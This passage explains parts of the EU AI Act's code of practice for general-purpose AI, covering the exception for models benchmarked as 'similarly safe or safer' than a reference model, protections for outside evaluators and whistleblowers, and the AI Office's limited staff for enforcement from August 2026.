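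The other exception is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The company must also not foresee any materially different way the model could cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk. Companies can therefore use light benchmarks in place of more demanding tests for the many models that are no more capable than their predecessors.

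The comparison depends on the quality of the benchmarks. If both models score 98% on an easy test, the result is little evidence of which is more dangerous. The code therefore requires up-to-date benchmarks and a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error. A more basic weakness is that a reference model need not have gone through the code's full assessment if it was on the market before the chapter was published, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. For those older models, a lack of evidence of danger can count in the company's favour, as it does for an untested chemical under EU labelling law.

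If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to complete the assessments it skipped. The newer model keeps its lighter treatment during that time, so the public bears the risk, but the deadline limits how long the doubt can last.

The code bars companies from retaliating, legally or technically, against outside evaluators who study a model after its release, as long as the evaluators follow rules on matters such as privacy and security. A company can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days, though it can delay longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing the findings would materially increase the risk. Companies do not have to give these evaluators access to models that qualify as similarly safe.

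The code gives employees less protection, listing non-retaliation against them only as one example of a healthy risk culture. The chairs of the drafting group saw a gap in the law and recommended a dedicated channel for whistleblowers at the AI Office. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has since opened a whistleblower tool.

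Because companies set their own tiers and margins, much depends on whether the AI Office can check them. The office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information three weeks later. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff, while the drafting group's chairs had wanted 100 for the office's safety unit. The chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, which would leave at least two of the 36 staff for each company. They also warned that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed it.
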